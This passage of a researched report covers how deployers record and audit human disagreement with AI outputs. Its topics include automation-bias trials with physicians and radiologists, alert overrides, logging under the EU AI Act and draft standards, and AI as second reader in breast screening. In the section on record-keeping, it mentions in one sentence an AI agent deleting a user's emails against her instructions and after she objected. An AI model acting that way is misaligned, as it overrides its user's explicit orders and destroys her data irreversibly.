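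Having people answer before they see the AI's output takes time and may reduce accuracy. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4 system's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own answers. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85% on average and took 631 seconds a case. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis, and they took 688 seconds. Chance could explain the overall gaps between the groups, but the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Comparing the other group's answers before and after they saw the analysis showed what the AI had changed. Their marks for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

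The trial also revealed a weakness in this design. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and this influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answers did not always help. The software should therefore store the AI's output before the AI receives the person's answer. Otherwise the AI, like a person, may adopt the answer it has seen, and the disagreement would go undetected.

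When *the person sees the output first*, she makes her decision with the AI's score or recommendation on display, and the software records whether the two match. This is the cheapest design, and it gives her the AI's help from the start. But it detects only overrides, and seeing the output first changes the judgement that the software compares with it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that even physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view.

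Wrong AI suggestions can make radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions and set the error rate, so the difference may be smaller with a real tool.

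The person and the system can also assess each case in parallel, without seeing each other's answers, and the software then compares the two. This prevents either from influencing the other, but every case needs a full human judgement, and someone has to settle the mismatches. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, cite a Swedish trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and arbitration rose by 38%. The number of mismatches also depends on where the deployer sets the threshold. If the system gives a score from 0 to 100 and the person says yes or no, moving the cut-off from 50 to 70 will create some disagreements and remove others, even though neither the scores nor the person's answers have changed. If both make the same mistake, the comparison does not detect it.

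Before launching a system, a deployer can run it silently alongside existing practice. The software scores every case, but staff decide as before, without seeing the scores. Someone later compares the scores with the staff's decisions, ideally once the reference outcomes are known. Hiding the scores keeps the AI from influencing human judgements, but also from preventing mistakes. A hospital should decide in advance whether anyone will act if the software flags a tumour that a radiologist has just dismissed.

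A silent run shows how often the staff and the system differ, but not what staff will do once they see the output. It is most informative when compared with cases in which staff do see the output, because some apparent deference, as in the simulated consultations described earlier, may be mistakes that people would have made anyway.

The remaining design *mixes known test cases into the queue*. Someone picks cases with an established answer, pairs some of them with a wrong output and adds them all to the reviewer's ordinary work. The software records whether the reviewer rejects each output, and the test cases must leave the queue before they affect anyone. This solves an enforcement problem that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) raise in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but bias is hard to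 prove when nobody can establish the right decision. The right decision in a test case is already known, though this limits the method to questions that have an established answer.

Good test cases take work to prepare, and judging an individual reviewer takes many of them. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 wrong outputs, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The tests should also include outputs that fail to flag a problem, because people can go wrong by assuming an unflagged case is fine as well as by following bad advice. But reviewers may recognise the planted cases, or become unusually alert if there are too many. Sossavi and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their study, where cancers were far more common than in ordinary screening.

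### How people respond to wrong outputs

Training people about AI does not reliably protect them from its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

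The physicians with the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so the difference measures the effect of wrong advice compared with right advice. Only part of it may be automation bias, because some of the physicians who received a wrong suggestion may have done no worse than they would have alone, and merely missed the help that the others got.

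People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this significantly more common than following incorrect advice, both at West Point, the US military academy, and among the general public. A deployer that looks only for staff who defer too readily to the AI could miss it.

Sossavi and colleagues studied both mistakes in breast screening. Four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A first reader, randomly chosen to be either an AI system or one of five other radiologists, had already drawn boxes around anything suspicious. The boxes looked the same in either case, and a second random draw determined whether the second reader was told if an AI or a person had drawn them. Second readers could confirm a box, dismiss it or add their own. Because they saw the boxes before judging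 the scan, nobody knows what they would have concluded alone.

After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI as when it came from a human (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). The paper attributes this mainly to second readers dismissing the AI's false alarms. But the AI raised so many false alarms that final decisions were still less accurate when it read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%).

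Knowing the first reader's identity also seemed to help second readers, who corrected an error in 19.1% of examinations when they knew it and in 13.6% when they did not. These percentages and the published test statistic match 84 and 60 corrections in two groups of 440 examinations, which together make up every examination in the study, including those that a human read first. The result is a reason to tell second readers whose work they are checking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of disclosing that the first reader was AI, although the paper's abstract presents it that way.

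Second readers corrected 213 (48%) of the 446 errors that first readers made in 1,760 readings, counted by breast. The percentages above do not measure this share. Second readers also turned 68 correct first readings into wrong ones, 55 by adding a false alarm and 13 by dismissing a cancer. The AI had found all 13 cancers, so no second reader dismissed a cancer that a colleague had correctly marked. Distrust of AI can't fully explain these dismissals, because in six of the 13 cases the second reader did not know the source of the first reading. Most of these tumours were small or faint, and the authors suggest that the many false alarms may have overloaded the readers.

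The study took place at one centre and used an AI threshold chosen for the experiment, and one author is from the company that makes the system. The correction rates are therefore a poor guide to what a screening programme should expect. The comparison between AI and human first readers is more reliable because assignment was random.

### What an override rate can show

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) discusses a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The law firm notes that a system with almost no overrides may be excellent, or its users may rely on it too much. Staff may also notice errors but keep quiet because objecting causes them trouble. The invented figures below, for 10,000 outputs in each situation, show how all three can produce the same override rate.

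| Situation | Wrong outputs | Errors noticed | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, attentive reviewer | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| Weak system, passive reviewer | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 900 |
| Weak system, reviewer afraid to object | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 900 |

A supervisor can use test cases to distinguish the attentive reviewer from the passive and frightened ones. If the supervisor plants 100 wrong outputs, the attentive reviewer should reject about 90, and each of the others about 10. The supervisor could then tell the other two apart by repeating the test anonymously, with no consequences for objecting. The frightened reviewer should now reject about 90, while the passive reviewer's result should barely change.

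Review time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. A quick decision may mean an easy case or a superficial look, as with the German scans tagged "normal". Checking whether a reviewer slows down on difficult cases or planted errors is more useful than comparing her average with a colleague's. Some times are short enough to show that the reviewer did not read the material, such as five seconds for a 30-page file.

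People can also state how confident they are, preferably before they see the output. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of physicians in each group agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses, yet some of them gave worse answers afterwards. A case deserves a second look if the reviewer was very sure of her first answer and still switched to the system's.

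A confidence rating for the output may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, together with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of three language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received all these cues together, so the trial can't show which helped.

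### Overrides of clinical alerts

High override rates are just as ambiguous. The best-studied examples are warnings in prescribing software, many of which come from fixed rules rather than AI. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about possible drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the average override rate is a poor measure of patient safety. The review had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared.

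Even people who override often may usually be right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, sampled eight overrides from each, and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate (68%). Some of the rest involved drug combinations that could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

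Many hospitals blame overridden alerts on *alert fatigue*, in which staff dismiss warnings because there are too many or because too few are relevant. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing override rates across types of alert. If the rates are similarly high for every type, fatigue is a likely cause, but if they differ, staff are being selective, perhaps with poor judgement. In one study it discusses, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Making the severity of these alerts clearer might then help more than reducing their number. Only 3 of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported whether overrides were appropriate.

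Averages can also hide a pattern within a single type of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings overall, but the rate was 4% in emergency medicine and 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients with a record of taking such a drug before and, by subtraction, 37 of 949 (4%) for patients without one. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again, although renewing old prescriptions out of habit would produce the same pattern.

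Sometimes the alert is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that told physicians to check a new patient's medicines if they opened the list before pharmacists had finished their part, so dismissing it was not a sign of carelessness. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can make dismissal a habit, causing clinicians to miss genuine alerts too. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore recommends tracking response times, reasons for overrides and later harm to patients alongside the override rate.

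### When disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing

An institution can lower its override rate by making it harder to disagree, without improving the system or the staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A caseworker who also has to face her supervisor may be even more reluctant to make corrections.

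Rejecting an AI output may require a longer form or a supervisor's signature, or cause staff to miss a target. If a claims handler can accept an output with one click but needs ten minutes to justify rejecting it, a quota of 40 files a day pressures her to accept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding outputs should not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures how many cases they process. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act makes the supplier responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Awareness of the bias won't help the claims handler much if her quota stays the same.

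A deployer can be justified in making overrides somewhat harder if staff usually make decisions worse when they override, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. Friction doesn't always stop staff from disagreeing, either. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores even when an override needed approval. But a deployer that discourages overrides can't cite the low number of them as evidence that its staff agree with the system.

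One remedy is to require reasons for agreement as well as for overrides. The two choices then take about the same effort, and a reviewer who agrees has to find something in the file that supports the output. But a reviewer who handles 200 outputs a day would spend more than an hour writing reasons, even at 20 seconds each. Staff will also learn which phrases are accepted. This already happens with overrides, where O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", explained little.

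Both objections are good arguments against requiring written reasons for every case, but a deployer could ask for them in a random sample of agreements. If the sample were one in 20, the same reviewer would write ten reasons a day, which takes about three minutes. The form could ask for the specific fact that decided the case, so that a colleague can check whether it is in the file and supports the decision. In the other cases, the reviewer could enter a yes or no before seeing the output. This takes only a moment once she has decided, and unlike a stock phrase, her answer can later turn out to be wrong.

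## What has to be recorded

The answer a reviewer gives before seeing the AI output is useful only if the software saves it with enough context for someone who didn't see the screen to understand the disagreement. That person may be a supervisor the next day, an engineer looking for a fault, or a tribunal member two years later.

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Phiri (2026) imagines a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation and a hospital that has to account for the override six months later. Phiri argues, without giving figures, that many organisations could show that an override took place, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw, which version of the model was running or whether she could still have intervened. Royce Priem, who replied to the post, adds that some of these facts exist only at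 the moment of decision, so no one can recover them afterwards.

### A record of one disputed case

The invented record below covers a single chest X-ray on which a radiologist rejected an AI alert.

| Item | Entry | Use to a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Input | X-ray taken on 9 March 2026 at 10:12. The software received no earlier images. | Shows what the system had to work with |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, alert at a score of 60 or more | Allows someone to reproduce the output |
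| Output as shown | Box in the upper right lung, "suspicious", 71 out of 100, displayed at 10:31 | Shows what the radiologist disagreed with |
| First judgement | "No follow-up", entered at 10:30 | Reveals any change of mind |
| What else she saw | Referral letter, and a 2023 X-ray from another hospital, opened at 10:32 | Shows what she knew that the system did not |
| Decision | "No follow-up", confirmed at 10:35 | Shows that she overrode the alert |
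| Reason | "Same mark, same size, on the 2023 image" | Gives a colleague something to check |
| Could it be undone? | Yes, freely until the report went out at 12:00 | Shows whether anyone could still have stepped in |
| Authority rule | Radiologist decides, no third reader | Shows who was entitled to settle it |
| Outcome | Unknown until 14 September 2026, when a CT scan showed a harmless scar | Shows who was right |

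If the record omitted the 2023 X-ray, the radiologist would appear to have dismissed a score of 71 within four minutes for no good reason. When the X-ray is included, a colleague can open both images and check whether the mark is the same size. The hospital can also see that the software never received the older image, and may be able to fix that.

The version and settings matter because software changes. If the hospital raises the alert threshold to 75 in April, anyone who runs the same X-ray through the system in May will get no alert, and may wonder what the radiologist was disagreeing with. The record also has to preserve the output as it appeared on her screen, because she may have seen only a red triangle when the software had calculated a probability to four decimal places.

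A record can easily omit whether the action could be undone. In this case, a colleague had 85 minutes to stop the report. When an AI agent deletes emails against its user's instructions, as in Summer Yue's case, the record needs the time of each deletion and each order to stop. Otherwise nobody can tell which emails the agent deleted after she objected.

The outcome is recorded last, and whoever adds it should not be able to edit the earlier entries. Mototsugu Shiraki, another participant in the discussion of Phiri's post, warns that people can rewrite their reasoning to fit the result if nobody recorded at the time what they were trying to achieve. The outcome will often stay blank, which means that nobody knows who was right. A hospital that counts blanks as correct decisions will overestimate its staff's accuracy.

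A deployer also needs some record of the cases in which the person and the system agreed, because it can't calculate an override rate without them. For most of these, a shorter entry is enough, containing the person's first judgement, the system's output and version, and the decision.

### What the AI Act requires

Much of this record goes beyond what the EU AI Act expressly requires. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that help the supplier and the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, Article 12 does not specify which events these are.

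It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identities of the people, normally two, who verified the result.

Knowing who checked a match lets an investigator question them. But Article 12(3) does not require the log to show what each person concluded, so a log could meet the minimum and still omit that one of them doubted the match. The article also does not require the log to keep the input from searches that found no match. If the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, the deployer may therefore have no image that would reveal the mistake.

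For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not expressly require a log of the decision-maker's first judgement, her final decision or her reason for an override. A supplier might still conclude that it must log overrides, because a sudden rise in them can be an early sign that a system has become unsafe. Even then, Article 12 concerns events that the AI system records automatically, so if the radiologist types her reason into the hospital's own reporting program, it may never appear in the AI system's log.

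The *12 records guide* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, quotes the retention rules from the 2024 text of the Act. Suppliers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

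Six months is too short for many disputes. Eisemann and colleagues expected to wait two or three years to learn which dismissed breast screening alerts had pointed to a cancer. A clinic that deleted its logs after six months would have nothing to compare with the diagnoses. The Act's requirement of an "appropriate" period arguably obliges such a clinic to keep its logs longer, but the Act doesn't say how long. A hospital that rents its software over the internet may not control the logs at all, so it has good reason to secure access in its contract.

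### Standards and official advice

Technical standards are supposed to specify in more detail what Article 12 requires. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, suppliers that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The logging standard, EN 18229-1, has not yet been cited. The draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), *prEN 18229-1*, went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027.

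The draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the supplier can check that it was operating as approved. This standard concerns the system's behavior, so a log could meet it without showing why a radiologist rejected an alert. The draft is more helpful on delayed outcomes. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the retention period must last until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

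The standard was originally going to cover more than logging. AESIA's guide, dated December 2025, still describes the standard as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but the title of the 2026 draft mentions only logging. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, lists a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, which became a new project in March. Part 3 may end up including requirements for recording a person's response to an output.

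EN 18229-1 relies in turn on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which sets out common requirements and an information model for logs, for use alongside a risk management system. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, explains that the draft requires logging during routine operation, during automated monitoring and when people intervene, so an override should produce an entry. According to the summary, entries cover errors and how the system handled them, with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The summary does not mention recording the person's reason for intervening.

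CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* dates the European consultation on this standard to November 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international version had reached its final draft by 5 June 2026, but that neither it nor EN 18229-1 was finished. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the first such standard, on quality management, was approved in June 2026.

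CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the work by letting drafts skip the final vote after a favourable consultation. Comments from the consultation are then deferred to the next version. If EN 18229-1 skips the vote, anyone who asks during the consultation for a field to record override reasons may not get it in the first edition.

AESIA's guides are not binding either, but they are more concrete. AESIA's (2025) companion guide on human oversight advises that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the person finally took. These records can show that a person overrode the system, but not that the person changed their mind, because AESIA does not ask for the person's first judgement to be recorded.

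The records guide adds the user, the time, the input data and its source, and the model's version and settings. The guide's example record for a system that evaluates employees for promotion includes the assessors' comments and the justification for each decision. Its example for an insulin pump includes the patient's blood glucose before and after each dose, so the record contains an outcome as well as a decision. AESIA suggests designing records by going through the measures an organisation has taken against each risk. For each measure, the organisation decides whether it will need evidence, what the record should contain, how long to keep it and who is responsible for it.

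### Refined and replaced decisions

An override record can also distinguish between a person who improved the wording of an output and one who made a different decision. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a format that does this. They work at Brightbeam AI, a company whose draft protocol lets people and AI agents record their shared work on a task. When a reviewer changes an agent's draft, the software stores:

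- a reference to the original draft, with a *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them
- the exact changes and the final version
- the reviewer's identity, her reason and the time
- any policies that apply, and tags for sorting similar cases
- an optional flag called `intent_preserved`

The flag is true if the reviewer kept the agent's decision but improved its presentation, and false if she replaced it. Shahid and colleagues argue that the two patterns need different fixes. An agent whose users mostly refine its drafts makes the right decisions but presents them badly, while one whose users mostly replace its decisions has poor judgement.

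Their own example shows that the flag is hard to apply. An agent drafts a reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged. The reviewer makes the tone warmer because the customer has been with the company for eight years and has had repeated problems. She also adds a sentence saying that she has requested a goodwill credit. The example sets the flag to true, yet the accounts department now has a credit request to handle. This edit is an override under the test suggested earlier, because the next person to read the document would act differently. A deployer that uses such a flag would need written rules for cases like this, and could ask a second person to label a sample of edits without seeing the reviewer's choice.

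In its more secure configurations, the protocol also stores each log entry's hash in the next entry. If someone rewrites a reason after learning the outcome, the hashes no longer match. This protects the record from tampering, but not from a reason that was untrue when the reviewer wrote it. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol has no defence against a person who approves a draft without reading it. They also warn against treating overrides as the correct answer, since reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

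The protocol records a refusal to decide as a separate event, so a later reader can distinguish a reviewer who judged that she should not settle the case from one who never opened it. The current version is a working draft. The company considers it ready for experiments and early pilots, but advises anyone who needs a stable format to wait for version 1.0.

### The recorder in automated cars

A driver who grabs the steering wheel has no time to type a reason, so the car has to record the event automatically. UN Regulation No. 157 requires this for cars with an automated lane keeping system, which steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and similar roads but may require the driver to take over. The car must have a data storage system that makes an entry whenever control passes between the driver and the lane keeping system, or the two interfere with each other.

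The recorder logs each activation and deactivation. For a deactivation, it records whether the driver used the off switch or overrode the system by steering, braking or accelerating. It also logs each *transition demand*, the system's request that the driver take over, with its cause, such as a planned motorway exit, a system failure or the driver unfastening the seat belt. Other entries record emergency manoeuvres, collisions, serious failures and occasions when the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input. Each entry has a date and a time to the second, and investigators can retrieve the software version.

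Suppose the recorder contains a transition demand for a system failure at 14:02:10, a steering override at 14:02:16 and a collision at 14:02:17. An insurer can see from these entries that the driver took over after the system failed, about a second before the crash. Without the first two, it would know only that a person was driving when the car crashed. The timestamps are in whole seconds, so the driver may have had control for anything from an instant to almost two seconds.

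The recorder does not show why the driver steered, what she saw or whether steering was sensible. Other evidence, such as the car's separate crash recorder, witnesses or video, might. But the recorder's fixed list of events has an advantage over free text, because the driver cannot fill it with stock phrases. Office software could combine the two by logging the sequence of events automatically and asking the person only for her reason.

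### When the record counts against the person who disagreed

A log of disagreements can also become evidence against the people in it. If a radiologist dismisses an alert and the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can show a jury that the computer found the tumour and the doctor ignored it.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had more than 1,300 US adults act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For each condition, the radiologist's mistake stayed the same while the researchers randomly varied what an AI system had found. When the AI had detected the brain bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79%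 and 64%.

Some participants also learned how often the AI's positive findings were false. In the brain bleed case, this lowered support for the patient from about 73% to 49%. In the cancer case, support fell only from about 79% to 73%. Participants responded individually to short written cases, without the expert witnesses, cross-examination and group deliberation of a real trial, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The difference between the versions still gives radiologists reason to worry about what the log will contain.

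The worry is greater because only mistaken overrides are likely to lead to lawsuits. Suppose a radiologist receives 100 alerts, of which 10 are real, and dismisses 80, including 2 of the real ones. Her 78 correct dismissals spare people unnecessary tests, but only the 2 wrong ones can lead to a lawsuit. She can protect herself by accepting alerts she believes are false, but her patients will then undergo needless scans and biopsies.

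Keeping no log would not solve this. The AI system's automatic log may preserve the alert anyway, and if the radiologist did not record her reason at the time, she has to defend herself from memory. In the invented record above, the 2023 X-ray is her best evidence that she took the alert seriously. The experiment is a reason to also record how often alerts of that type were false at the time, so that her lawyer could put the single missed tumour in context.

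In the United States, pilots and controllers can send safety reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional rule violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Few radiologists would write in a patient's file that they no longer trust an alert, or that they accepted one against their own judgement for fear of blame, so a hospital could give them a similar channel for admitting it.

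This kind of protection becomes harmful if it hides the case record. A hospital could put every override reason in a confidential safety file and leave the patient with only the final decision. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 sensibly keeps certain safety reports out of most lawsuits without protecting the patient's original medical record. By the same principle, the AI output, the human decision and the reason for it belong in the case record, while a radiologist's later reflections on what went wrong can go into the protected report.

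### Privacy, surveillance and the affected person's evidence

The times in the radiologist's record are harmless for a single case, but over a month they show how fast she works, how often she disagrees with the software and perhaps when she takes breaks. Remy Wehrung, who also replied to Phiri, expects organisations to use AI agents to capture the context of each decision automatically, because people could not do this at scale. Automatic capture would produce fuller records, but also much closer monitoring of staff.

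The AI Act does not settle how far an employer may go. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act after the changes of July 2026, Article 2(7) applies EU data protection law to personal data processed under the Act, and Article 2(11) allows laws and collective agreements that give workers more protection. A union could therefore try to negotiate a rule barring managers from disciplining anyone based on an individual override rate.

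The affected person needs enough of the record to challenge the decision. She usually needs the AI's output, the information behind it, the human decision and the reason for that decision, but not the reviewer's name or a history of the reviewer's other cases. A deployer can therefore replace the name with a code and let only a small group outside the reviewer's line of management look up the name.

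This separation will not work in every dispute. If a rejected employee claims that one assessor discriminates against women, she needs a comparison of that assessor's decisions across many candidates. AESIA's promotion example identifies the user behind each action partly so that the employer can detect discriminatory conduct early. She may also need the review times to show that the assessor did not read her file. In such cases the employee's need for evidence should outweigh the assessor's privacy, but someone other than the assessor's manager should decide what to release and should remove details about the other candidates.

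Much of the record also concerns the affected person's health, income or family. Shahid and colleagues admit that their protocol has not fully solved confidentiality, and recommend keeping sensitive material out of log entries that nobody can change. For the X-ray case, this would mean storing the images and the referral letter in an encrypted archive with its own deletion date. The permanent log would contain only a reference and a hash. After the hospital deletes an image, the hash can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but it cannot restore the image. The deletion date therefore has to fall after the complaint deadline, and the hospital has to suspend deletion while a dispute is open.

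## Third-person arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening programmes settled disagreements between human readers long before anyone proposed replacing one reader with AI. Their results show whether real arbiters perform as well as the earlier calculations require.

### How double reading works

In the NHS, two trained readers must judge every mammogram. At some centres, but not all, the second reader sees the first reader's opinion. Guidance from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, updated in March 2024, lets each service choose which cases go to arbitration before it decides whether to *recall* a woman (invite her back for further tests). Some services arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, for example to bring down a high recall rate. The arbiter can be a third reader or a small panel.

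A third reader who arbitrates alone must be at consultant level. She should also read at least 5,000 cases a year and work in the clinics that examine recalled women, where she learns which suspicious marks turn out to be cancer. Most of these criteria come from Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), which is based on expert opinion. The criteria do not include a minimum share of disputes that an arbiter must settle correctly.

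Screening is an unusually good test of arbitration because both readers answer the same yes-or-no question about the same images, and their answers are recorded before the arbiter decides. Researchers can then check who was right by looking for later cancers. Some, called *interval cancers*, cause symptoms before the next screening. They make up about a quarter of breast cancers in screened women, according to *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*. Others are found at the next screening, which in the UK is three years later. This evidence is incomplete because a slow-growing tumour in a woman the arbiter cleared may stay hidden until after researchers stop following her.

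### AI as the second reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, *Nature Cancer*, March 2026) tested what happens when software replaces the second reader and people still arbitrate. The software came from Google, which employs several of the researchers. They selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly screened in 2016, and excluded 4,398, nearly all because the software could not process their scans. For the remaining 45,602, they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

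The researchers compared two versions of the process for the same women. One used the opinions of the two original human readers, and the other replaced the second reader with the software. Whenever either version required arbitration under the centre's own rules, a pair of readers examined the scan afresh and decided together. In all, 22 readers settled 8,732 cases this way, 3,449 from the all-human version and 5,283 from the AI version. Only one of the 22 had used AI before.

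The researchers aimed to show that the AI version was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here five percentage points, on both *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that the process flags, and *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom it clears. After arbitration, sensitivity was 1.2 points higher with AI (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2) and specificity was 0.3 points higher (0.0 to 0.6), so the AI version was non-inferior on both.

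Five percentage points was a wide margin for specificity. Among the 44,879 women without cancer, it would have allowed up to about 2,240 extra needless recalls, whereas the human version produced only about 1,600 in total. The result did not depend on the margin being this wide, and Warren and colleagues accept that they could have set a stricter one.

The table below converts their percentages into numbers of women with cancer.

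| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Sensitivity | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
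| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the human and the AI together had flagged 124 of the cancers that were found later, compared with 51 for the two humans. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21. The AI could have led to earlier diagnosis of dozens of cancers, but the arbiters dismissed most of the cases it had flagged early.

They also removed most of the false alarms, cutting the number of women without cancer who faced a recall in the AI version from about 5,300 to 1,400. All of the improvement in specificity over the human version came from the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, where replacing a reader with AI more than doubled the number of arbitrations. At the other centre, which arbitrates every proposed recall anyway, specificity was 96.6% in both versions. The improvement may therefore be due more to the extra arbitration than to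 the AI.

The first row of the table shows that two qualified panels can disagree about the same cancer. The original readers and arbiters had caught all 352 of these cancers, but when new pairs judged the disputed scans in the all-human version, they dismissed 26 of the cancers. Real panels may do better, because no woman's care depended on the new pairs' answers, and for some cases they had no note of where the original reader had seen something suspicious.

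Studies of this kind can also change how radiologists read scans. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which half the women had cancer and radiologists flagged 59% of the scans without AI help. In ordinary screening, radiologists had flagged only 34% of the same scans. Warren and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using a representative group of women.

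### Correct recalls that the arbiters overruled

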